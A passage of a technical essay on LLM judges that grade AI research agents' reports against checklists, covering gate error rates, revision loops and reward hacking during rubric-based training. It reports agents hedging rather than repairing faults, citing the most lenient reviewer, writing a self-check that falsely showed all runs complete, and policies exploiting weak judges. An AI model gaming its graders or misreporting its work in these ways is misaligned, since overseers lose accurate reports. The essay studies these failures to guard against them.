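Only 8 of the 24 rejections, about a third, are correct. The gate is still useful, because it lowers the share of defective reports from 10% before the review to under 3% among those that pass. But in the other 16 rejections, the worker is told to fix something that isn't broken. If the errors on sound reports clustered completely in the same reports, the gate would reject only about one of the 90, and roughly 90% of its rejections would be correct. If the errors all fell on one checklist item, it would reject 18 sound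 reports, and 31% of its rejections would be correct.

A minimum total rejects far fewer sound reports. With 20 equally weighted items, a pass mark of 90% and independent errors at 95% accuracy, the supervisor rejects a sound report only if it makes three or more mistakes, which happens about 8% of the time. However, an otherwise sound report with one serious defect can fail one more item and still pass, so it passes about 75% of the time even if the supervisor always spots the defect. A sensible rule therefore combines a few must-pass items, for faults that would make the report unusable, with a minimum total for everything else. Must-pass items that ordinary code can check, such as whether a cited work exists, add little risk of wrongful rejection.

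### Checking a verdict again before it counts

When a developer asks for several verdicts on a must-pass item, the rule for combining them matters. Lee and colleagues run their judge four times and pass an item only if at least three verdicts are positive. *TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026) uses a stricter rule. It has AI agents design experiments for simulated versions of real laboratories and report the results. Each of the 52 tasks has a few core items, and a run that misses full credit on any of them scores zero. When the judge gives a core item full credit, two further calls check the decision, and the item fails if either disagrees.

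The table compares these rules with a simple majority. It assumes that the calls are independent and that each call passes a satisfied item 95% of the time and an unsatisfied item 20% of the time.

| An item passes if | A satisfied item passes | An unsatisfied item passes | Sound reports rejected, with 20 must-pass items |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call passes it | 95.0% | 20.0% | 64% |
| At least 2 of 3 calls pass it | 99.3% | 10.4% | 14% |
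| At least 3 of 4 calls pass it | 98.6% | 2.7% | 25% |
| All 3 calls pass it | 85.7% | 0.8% | 95% |

Requiring three positive verdicts out of four reduces both kinds of error. Requiring all three calls to agree almost eliminates false passes, but it would make a gate with 20 items unusable. It is more reasonable for a gate with a few core items, although on these assumptions even a gate with three items would reject 37% of sound reports.

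In practice, Wan and Zhu's judge seems to do much better than that. When they replayed an expert's route through each task, the average score was 97.8 out of 100, which allows only about one wrongful zero in 52 tasks. The test favours the judge because the expert routes and the checklists come from the same laboratory records. Wan and Zhu also found that repeating a judgment had little effect, so with this judge, extra calls change little under any of these rules.

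### Strict and flexible wording

A developer worried about false passes may tell the supervisor to be strict. Peng and colleagues tested this on a fifth of RuVerBench by adding one of two short instructions to their default prompt. In the strict version, they told the judge to pass an item only if the work met it explicitly and completely, and to fail anything implicit, ambiguous or partial. In the flexible version, they told the judge to accept equivalent wording. The table shows the change in balanced accuracy, in percentage points.

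| Judge | Reports, flexible | Reports, strict | Coding trajectories, flexible | Coding trajectories, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | +1.8 | −4.0 | −2.5 | −9.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −1.3 | −2.5 | −8.1 | −1.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | +2.4 | −2.9 | −4.1 | −4.6 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | −0.3 | +1.0 | +1.8 | +2.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.5 | −2.6 | −5.6 | +8.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.7 | +0.4 | −5.2 | +11.8 |

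The strict instruction changed accuracy by −9.2 to +11.8 points, with both extremes on coding trajectories. On research reports, the changes ranged from −4.0 to +1.0 points, and four of the six judges became less accurate. The default prompt for reports already told the judge to fail partial answers and accept equivalent wording, so each added instruction mostly shifted the emphasis between those two rules.

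On trajectories, the strict instruction helped the two weakest judges most and hurt the strongest one most. The weaker judges may have been passing too many unsatisfied items, which the strict instruction would correct, while an already careful judge may have begun to fail good work. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because, as in the batching test, few of the coding items are unsatisfied. A developer therefore can't assume that a strict instruction that helped one supervisor will help another.

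Balanced accuracy also doesn't show whether a prompt has replaced false passes with false fails. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) measures this with leniency, which it defines as the share of a judge's errors that are false passes. A judge with 20 errors, 15 of them false passes, has a leniency of 75%, whether it made those errors on 100 items or 10,000.

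The judge's task was much simpler than grading a research report. Given a hard question, a model's answer and the verified correct answer, the judge decided whether the model was right. There were 600 questions and 60 judge designs, which combined ten models with three levels of prompt detail and two levels of reasoning effort. The shortest prompt gave only the task. The longest added classification rules, a step-by-step procedure and more examples.

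Average accuracy was 96.5%. More detailed prompts barely affected it, but they changed the kind of errors the judge made. Leniency, the share of errors that were false passes, fell from 81.3% with the shortest prompt to 52.4% with the longest. At 96.5% accuracy, a judge makes 21 errors on 600 answers. About 17 of these would be false passes and 4 false fails with the shortest prompt, compared with about 11 and 10 with the longest.

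The choice of model mattered more, shifting leniency by up to 56.1 points. Under every design, almost all of Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors were false passes. A related Google model had written the answers, so a preference for familiar work could partly explain this. Lower reasoning effort did not noticeably change accuracy or leniency.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the correct labels partly from the judges themselves. They accepted any verdict that at least 90% of the judge designs agreed on, and settled only the other 47 answers by hand. Mistakes that nearly all the judges shared would not count as errors. The longest prompt also differed from the shortest in several ways, so we can't tell from the study which part made judges stricter.

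A slightly stricter prompt can make a gate reject many more sound reports. If the prompt raises the chance of failing a satisfied item from 1% to 2%, a gate with 20 must-pass items rejects 33% of sound reports instead of 18%. Developers testing a new prompt should count false passes and false fails separately, because overall accuracy may stay the same while the gate's behaviour changes considerably.

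### After a rejection

LangChain's *Grading rubrics*, the documentation for its RubricMiddleware component, describes a revision loop much like the one around Anthropic's grader, with feedback on each failed item. The loop ends successfully only when every item passes, so if a developer uses a 20-item checklist written for weighted scoring, failing even one minor item is grounds for rejection.

LangChain's grader also reviews the work at most three times by default. If the grader still requests changes after the third review, the loop stops with the status "max_iterations_reached". If the grader crashes, the loop stops with the status "grader_error". The worker's latest draft remains in both cases, so a program must check the final status before delivering the draft. Otherwise, it could release a report that failed its review or never had one. For an important report, the safest response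 to either status is to refer the report to a person.

The limit also protects against chance. Suppose a supervisor misses a certain defect 20% of the time, and the worker submits the same faulty report three times without fixing it. If the reviews are independent, the chance that the report passes at least once is

1 − 0.8³ = 0.488

or about 49%. LangChain starts a new series of reviews if a program submits the same checklist again after a final verdict, so an automatic restart could give the report six chances instead of three. It would then pass 74% of the time.

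Correlated errors make a defect less likely to get through at least one of several reviews. If the supervisor always misses the same 20% of defects and always catches the rest, the figure stays at 20% however many reviews there are. If only half of the misses are consistent, so that the supervisor always misses 10% of defects and misses each of the others about 11% of the time, about 37% of defects would get through at least one of three reviews.

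Resubmission also lets through sound reports that the supervisor rejected by mistake. If the reviews are independent, the gate from the earlier example would pass more than 99% of sound reports within three attempts. However, it would also pass about five of the ten defective reports, compared with two after a single review. The developer can prevent much of this increase by having ordinary code compare the drafts. If neither the passage behind a failed item nor its source has changed, the supervisor can keep its earlier verdict instead of judging the item again. To contest a verdict, the worker should have to point to the evidence, not just resubmit the report.

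Feedback can also cause problems. *AdaPRA* (2026), a system that reviews data-science agents, gives each item an importance score, a reason and a suggested action. The worker receives only the items that cross a failure threshold, with the most important first. *Trace2Eval* (2026) adds a check before the worker receives any feedback. One agent identifies weaknesses, another turns them into instructions, and a third checks that the instructions are feasible and faithful to the original request. Two-thirds of the rejections in the earlier example were wrong, and a check like this could prevent some of the unnecessary revisions that a gate causes.

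### Whether revision improves the work

In a revision round, a research agent receives the question, its earlier drafts and the feedback on each, and writes a new report. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) concludes that research agents revise reports unreliably. Some agents, such as the one in *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (2026), repeat their planning, searching and writing in every round, so a passage that satisfied the checklist before may disappear. The supervisor therefore has to check every item again, including those the previous draft passed.

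Using a checklist during the work seems to help. *Learning to Evaluate Before Improving* presents AutoSciRub, which draws on the literature and the available data to write a checklist for a scientific task before the research starts. The worker uses the checklist to plan its analyses, and the system later uses it to find unmet items and guide revisions. On the ResearchClawBench benchmark, AutoSciRub raised scores by 2.08 points on average across three models, and by 2.95 points when three agent programs ran the same model. On 20 tasks from another benchmark, AstaBench, the average gain was 16.8 points.

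The worker has the checklist from the beginning, which helps even without a second attempt, so these gains don't come from revision alone. To isolate the effect of feedback, researchers need to compare a revision guided by the checklist with an unguided second attempt at the same draft. *Trace2Eval* includes this comparison in its design. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) made a similar comparison on six expert writing tasks and counted how many items on a reference checklist each text satisfied. After three rounds, revision with an explicit checklist produced larger average gains than revision without one, and a checklist learned from experts' comments did best.

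The number of rounds varies with the worker. Under *Writer-R1*'s 90% rule, six writing models averaged between 0.68 and 2.45 revisions per request.

Feedback may improve a paper's writing more easily than its research. *APRES* (2026) had models revise scientific papers over several rounds. Borderline papers ended with higher predicted quality than rejected ones, and *APRES* interprets this as a sign that the method fixes presentation better than fundamental scientific flaws. The evidence is weak because borderline papers probably had higher scores before revision too, and a model predicted the quality.

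### Caveats instead of repairs

Stronger evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton-led project that gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. The papers' original authors then reviewed the agents' answers, in what the team calls a shadow evaluation. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate budget for experiments. It could ask for reviews from three outside AI tools and from a second agent that saw only the finished paper and a conference review form.

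The second agent never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision. Its reviews raised many of the problems that the human authors later identified. For example, both the agent and the human expert objected that the traits studied in one paper were hand-picked. The worker mostly narrowed its claims and added caveats in response, and didn't reconsider its data or methods. The human authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The caveats had become a fault too, as one of the human authors described the writing as "dense and heavily hedged".

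Criticism sometimes led to new work. After a score of 3 out of 10, one agent ran stronger experiments that the reviewer had asked for, and a later test overturned the paper's main claim. But neither agent changed its basic approach after the first ten hours. Kirgis and colleagues attribute the poor response partly to the reviews, which mixed the most damaging objections with many minor ones. The agents treated them all as similarly important. *AdaPRA*'s ordering by importance might help, although the shadow evaluations didn't test it.

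The agents also gave too much weight to favourable reviews. One outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports, although the other reviewers were much more critical. A worker that can choose among supervisors may therefore rely on the most lenient one, so the developer should decide in advance which verdict counts.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Nearly all the same failures appeared when one experiment was repeated with GPT-5.6 Sol, but stronger models have since replaced both that model and the original one. In the essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, members of the core team acknowledge that they are known for a particular position on self-improving AI, which could affect how they designed and interpreted the study. The results also provide little evidence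 about the AI reviewers' accuracy, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked equally good.

Lee and colleagues found similar behaviour when they read the records of 64 submissions, a larger sample that included newer models. In 34, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement but documented the shortfall or accepted a weaker solution when it should have kept working. In 58, the agent was too lenient when it checked its own work. Claude Fable 5, for instance, left four planned experiments out of its schedule, then wrote a completion check based on that schedule, which reported that all 41 runs were complete. The agents could relaunch and review their work up to five times, but they had no outside supervisor to tell them what was missing.

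Adding a caveat is sometimes the right repair. If the four-day-week report omits that the 40-firm trial had no comparison group, one sentence fixes it. But a caveat doesn't fix the false claim about the software company. The worker might change the sentence to "Output at the software company appears to have risen, although the evidence is limited", which sounds more careful but still has no measurement behind it. A supervisor that checks only whether the report acknowledges its limitations would pass the new version, but it would still fail the must-pass item on measurements of output. The feedback can make evasion harder by naming the acceptable repairs, which are to find a page that measures the company's output or to remove the claim and change the conclusion about all three trials.

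## What happens when the worker is trained on the checklist score

If a developer trains the worker on the supervisor's scores, a habit that the supervisor overrates can spread to every report the worker writes afterwards, whereas a worker that only receives feedback uses it to revise one report.

### From a score to a change in the worker

Most of the experiments below use a training method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model in training, known as the policy, writes several answers to the same question, and a judge scores each one against the checklist. The method then calculates each answer's advantage:

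advantage = (the answer's score − the group's average score) / the standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Nothing else about the quality of an answer affects the update.

Suppose the worker answers the four-day-week question twice, producing Reports A and B from the scoring example. Report A presents staff opinion as a measurement of output, while Report B only leaves out a caveat.

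| | Score of A | Score of B | What training makes more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supervisor notices A's fault | 0.67 | 0.80 | Reports like B |
| The supervisor misses A's fault | 1.00 | 0.80 | Reports like A |

One wrong verdict reverses what the worker learns from this pair. Fan and Yoon (2026) likewise note in *MetaRubric* that correcting one wrong credit can change an answer's advantage from positive to negative.

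Consistent mistakes do more harm than random ones, which favour different behaviour each time. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, capture the difference by splitting the judge's score into three parts:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

One definition of reward hacking is a period of training in which the average bias rises while the average true quality stays level or falls. This can happen even if the worker knows nothing about the judge. Some of its attempts will contain whatever the judge overrates, and those attempts will score higher, so training will make the behaviour more common in the next batch.

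### Planting a known bias

In ordinary training nobody can observe true quality directly, so a rising score could mean better answers or more bias. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues added a bias they could track. One judge scored each answer against its checklist. A second judge added 0.5 to the score if the answer had a chosen feature, which was a set of words, a tone, a layout or self-praise. They used the first judge's score as a proxy for true quality.

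The team trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, in eight runs that combined the four features with two sets of questions. Hacking appeared in six of the runs.

| Questions | Rewarded feature | Early link with good answers (odds ratio) | Training step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Following instructions | Layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
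| Health | Tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

An odds ratio above 1 means that the feature was more common in good answers than in poor ones during the first 60 steps. Within each set of questions, hacking began sooner for features with a higher ratio. Rewarding good answers probably also spreads the features that often appear in them, until a feature is common enough for the bonus to drive its spread. Three runs per set is weak evidence for this explanation. The late starts are still a warning to developers, because a 200-step test run would have missed three of the six cases.

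Hacking usually spread quickly once it began. In five of the six runs, the rate of the rewarded feature rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. The exception was the run that rewarded layout, which the model produced only 66% of the time even when the team asked for it directly.

The hacking also damaged the model's abilities. On a separate instruction-following test, the model scored 31.7 before training and 33.3 after training without the planted bias, but only 23.7 to 27.3 after the three runs with hacking. On HealthBench, it scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without the bias, and 36.1 to 44.4 after the runs with hacking.

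The planted bonus was large. The team counted any answer with an ordinary score above 0.5 as a success, so the feature alone was worth about as much as a decent answer. Natural biases are probably smaller, although at bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, too, features with a weaker link to good answers took longer to emerge.

### How many new credits a stronger panel rejects

Mahmoud and colleagues studied the errors that judges make without any planted bias. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical questions or 19,800 science questions, each with its own weighted checklist. The taxonomy of wrong verdicts is based on the large collection of false passes from these runs.

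They trained the worker twice in each subject, once with a weak judge and once with a strong one. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the majority of a panel of three frontier models on 83% of medical items and 76% of science items. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the majority on 92% of items in both subjects. The same panel had identified those false passes, and its verdicts were not used in training.

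Every 25 steps, the policy answered the same 300 test questions in its subject. An item counts as newly credited if the training judge passes it now but failed it at the previous check. As before, the new credit counts as wrong if the whole panel rejects it.

exploitation rate = total weight of the wrong new credits / total weight of all new credits

For example, if the judge newly credits items worth 50 points and the whole panel rejects items worth 20 of those points, the rate is 40%. The formula leaves out items the policy already satisfied, so it measures what the policy learned in the latest stretch of training.

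| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, with no upward trend | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

With the weak judge, most of the apparent progress late in training was false. The strong judge reduced the problem considerably, but roughly a fifth of its new credits were still wrong. Using larger policies didn't help, since with the weak judge in medicine, the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models also started with wrong-credit rates near 39%, which rose by about 25 points.

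These rates are far above the weak judge's ordinary error rate before training, when false passes made up only about 10% of all medical items. However, the exploitation rate counts false passes as a share of new credits alone. It also includes items whose verdicts changed by chance. These items make up more of the new credits as real learning slows, which may explain part of the rise. Requiring all three panel members to reject an item, though, makes the measure conservative.

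Training with the weak judge did improve the policy somewhat. In medicine, the panel's own checklist score for the policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. HealthBench, graded by GPT-4.1, was used as an independent check.

| Training judge | HealthBench before training | Best score | Score at step 450 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.214 | 0.293 (step 200) | 0.277 |
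| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.214 | 0.319 (step 350) | 0.316 |

The run with the weak judge lost about 19% of its gain after the peak, calculated from the paper's scores (the figure in the paper's text is 25%). The run with the strong judge levelled off and kept nearly all of its gain.

Small judges newer than GPT-4o-mini have the same problem. Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with GPT-5.4-mini. In both runs the training score rose while the score from a panel of three stronger judges fell.

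They also tested whether credit depended on the required content. They had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied a particular item from 1,000 answers that had received credit in training. The two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-mini, still passed the item in 82.0% and 69.8% of cases. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements, the judges passed it in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases. Deleting the required content therefore lowered the pass rates by only 11 and 25 percentage points more than deleting generic statements did. However, some of the original credits were presumably wrong already, which would leave little to delete.

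### Warning signs during training

Running three frontier judges on every item is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a signal that needs no outside judge. The policy writes ten answers to each question with the checklist in its prompt. The researchers then measure how probable each answer is under the same policy, with and without the checklist in the prompt.

signal = average log-probability per token without the checklist − average log-probability per token with it

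The signal is normally below zero, because an answer the policy writes when it can see the checklist is less probable when it can't. As the signal approaches zero, the policy's ordinary answers become more like those it writes with the checklist.

In all four runs, the signal's correlation with the panel's score was 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so with the weak judge it did not show that real progress had stopped. Using the signal to decide when to stop training had a modest benefit in these tests. Across the three model sizes, stopping at the signal's peak lost at most 0.13% in panel score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the training score's peak.

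The panel also scored answers much higher when the model could see the checklist while writing them. Even without training, the model scored 0.75 on medical questions with the checklist, about twice what it scored without the checklist after training with the weak judge.

Another approach is to look for changes in the answers themselves. Wang and colleagues built a language-model agent that reads the training logs, compares early answers with late ones and estimates when a suspicious habit became established. It had no access to the separate scores for quality and planted bias. Its best version's estimates were off by an average of 20 steps across the six hacked runs. Two simpler monitors, which examined each step in isolation, missed the hacking in three of those runs. Every run in this comparison contained hacking, so the result doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

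### When the checklist leaves something out

A judge can apply a checklist correctly and still reward worse answers if the checklist omits something that matters. The probability signal can't detect this because it measures only how well the policy has learned the checklist.

Mahmoud and colleagues tested for this failure by comparing the original model's answers to 500 medical questions with those of the model trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the checklist, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged the same pairs without the checklist.

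The judges without a checklist also rated each answer from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual accuracy | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

After training, the answers were nearly three times as long, up from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, and contained more false claims. The checklists help explain this, because about 90% of their weight was on items that rewarded an answer for containing something. The trained model satisfied 42.5% of that weight, up from 27.6%. On items that required a fact to be correct or ruled something out, it satisfied slightly less of the weight than before, 49.6% compared with 51.6%. These are correlations, and the team did not test the explanation by retraining the model with a different mix of items.

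The verdict against the trained model depends partly on the instructions given to judges without a checklist, which were to count false claims and to rank a long answer with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. This rule is sensible for medical advice, but it favours the original model's shorter answers, and no doctors compared the two models' answers. The fall in accuracy is harder to dismiss because all three judges reported it.

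The conflict was smaller on HealthBench, whose checklists give more weight to checking facts and ruling out faults. On 33% of the questions with a clear winner under both methods, the judges preferred the trained model when they used the checklist but the original model when they didn't, compared with 70% on the team's own questions. The overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. The more balanced checklists may have helped, but the questions were also different.

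Using a stronger judge in training also reduced the drop in the overall rating given without a checklist, but did not prevent it. In medicine, that rating fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and 0.95 after training with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

The four-day-week checklist would have the same weakness without its fault item, because Report A would then earn full marks. If a checklist rewards a false claim, as in Qin and colleagues' ivermectin example, a more accurate judge will reward that claim more reliably.

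### Changing the reward during training

Checklist training usually rewards the same items at every step, so a shortcut that satisfies one of them always earns reward. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random share of the items from the reward at each step. The remaining items are the same for every answer to a given question, which keeps the scores comparable. A shortcut for one item then earns reward only some of the time, while a generally better answer should score well on whichever items remain. Tests always use the full checklist.

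They trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the models on separate benchmarks. The table shows its scores for the largest model, in percent.

| Share of items dropped | HealthBench-Hard, best | HealthBench-Hard, average of steps 400–600 | ResearchQA, best | ResearchQA, average of steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
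| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. By step 600, the ResearchQA score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the checklist items dropped. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have helped more, since its best score was about ten points above the late average with dropout. But finding that peak requires periodic checks by a stronger judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost at least 20 times as much per token as the training judge. Dropout needs no extra judging, and a developer can combine it with early stopping.

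The gains were less consistent in smaller models. Dropping half the items raised the 4-billion-parameter model's HealthBench-Hard score by 3.0 points but did not raise the 1.7-billion-parameter model's. Dropping 60% was too much for the largest model, whose late average on HealthBench-Hard was 0.5 points below that of ordinary training. Another method, which gives more weight to items that best separate the answers to a question, scored 27.0, also below ordinary training.

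Overlapping items weaken dropout. If three items ask for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear in only 12.5% of steps (0.5³), so the shortcut still earns reward in the other 87.5%. Yang and colleagues therefore tried removing similar items together, which improved the results further at every model size. They ran each setting only once. Claude's grading also used checklists, so the results provide little evidence about faults that no item covers. A developer can combine dropout with *RubricArmor*, which repairs the checklist before training starts.

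Fan and Yoon change how the judge awards credit. For each item, the judge scores whether the answer satisfies the requirement, whether it contains the required content and whether the evidence supports it. The credit for the item is the lowest of the three scores. Between stages of training, the system also rewrites unclear items and gives more weight to the kinds of item that the model being trained keeps failing.

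On PubMedQA, a test of medical questions, this method beat ordinary GRPO by 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points. But it beat the best of three other training methods by only 0.2 to 1.8 points, with one run of each, so most of the gain over GRPO may reflect a weak baseline. Removing the evidence checks lowered scores by 1.2 points on HealthBench-Hard and 2.6 on a test with dental X-rays, which suggests that the checks help.

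### Evidence from trained research agents

The experiments so far trained models on question answering, mostly in medicine and science. A research worker also searches, reads pages and cites them, and its developers can reward those steps separately.

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter research agent on checklists that change as the agent learns. At each step, the agent writes eight reports on the same question. A model compares the reports and the search results behind them, then writes new checklist items, including fault items for bad habits. The system keeps up to five of these items for each question, choosing those on which the reports' scores differ most.

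The agent's average on four benchmarks rose from 53.9 to 65.6 after 4,000 training steps. In a separate comparison, leaving out the new items lowered the average by up to 2 points, and the gap widened as training continued. Choosing the items that best separate the reports resembles the weighting method that did badly in the dropout experiments. The same result may not occur here because the items keep changing.

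Long training evidently doesn't always end in decline. On ResearchQA, this agent improved from 68.5 to 75.7, while the policy in the dropout experiments lost more than 20 points from its peak within 600 steps. Both started from Qwen3-8B, but the training judges, the checklists and the use of search all differed, so this comparison can't isolate the cause.

Shao and colleagues found that a higher training score still did not necessarily mean better benchmark results. They also switched off a separate reward for citations after step 650, because it slowed training and no longer seemed to help. They saw no overall harm in a comparison up to step 1,300, where the average was 61.2 without the reward and 60.6 with it. But they switched it back on at step 3,350 because citation performance had dropped. A quality can apparently hold up long after developers stop rewarding it and then decline, so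 they need to keep measuring it.

A weak judge lowered scores less here than the medical experiments might suggest. The average after 1,000 steps was 58.3 when Qwen3-8B, the model the agent started from, judged the reports and wrote the checklist items, and 59.6 when GPT-4.1-mini judged the reports and GPT-4.1 wrote the items. But the weak judge in medicine also produced real gains at first, and 1,000 steps may have been too few for a decline to appear.

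Changing the checklists during training may also be unnecessary if the original ones are good enough. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) collect evidence on a topic, then use it to write both the research question and its checklist. Their agent, trained with fixed checklists, averaged 68.3 on three benchmarks after 140 steps, while an earlier version of DR Tulu averaged 68.2 after 1,900. The two projects used different questions and training data, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of keeping checklists fixed.

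A better-controlled comparison kept the questions the same and trained for 75 steps. Agents averaged 67.1 with the evidence-based checklists, 64.8 with checklists that a model wrote from the question alone, and 63.3 when the model searched for information first. Zhu and colleagues then changed three to five facts in each of 750 reports. The original report failed to outscore the altered one in 46 cases with the evidence-based checklists, compared with 99 with the search-based ones. The worker has less to gain from stating false facts when they lower its reward more often.

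Even with good checklists, training for more than about one pass through the 9,000 questions brought no further improvement and could make the agent worse. With 18,000 questions, longer training raised the average score to 69.4.

Most of the evidence on both agents comes from benchmarks in which language models grade reports against set criteria. A broad collapse would show up in these scores, but a loss of accuracy and concision might not. The medical answers had such a loss, and it became visible only when the judges graded without a checklist.
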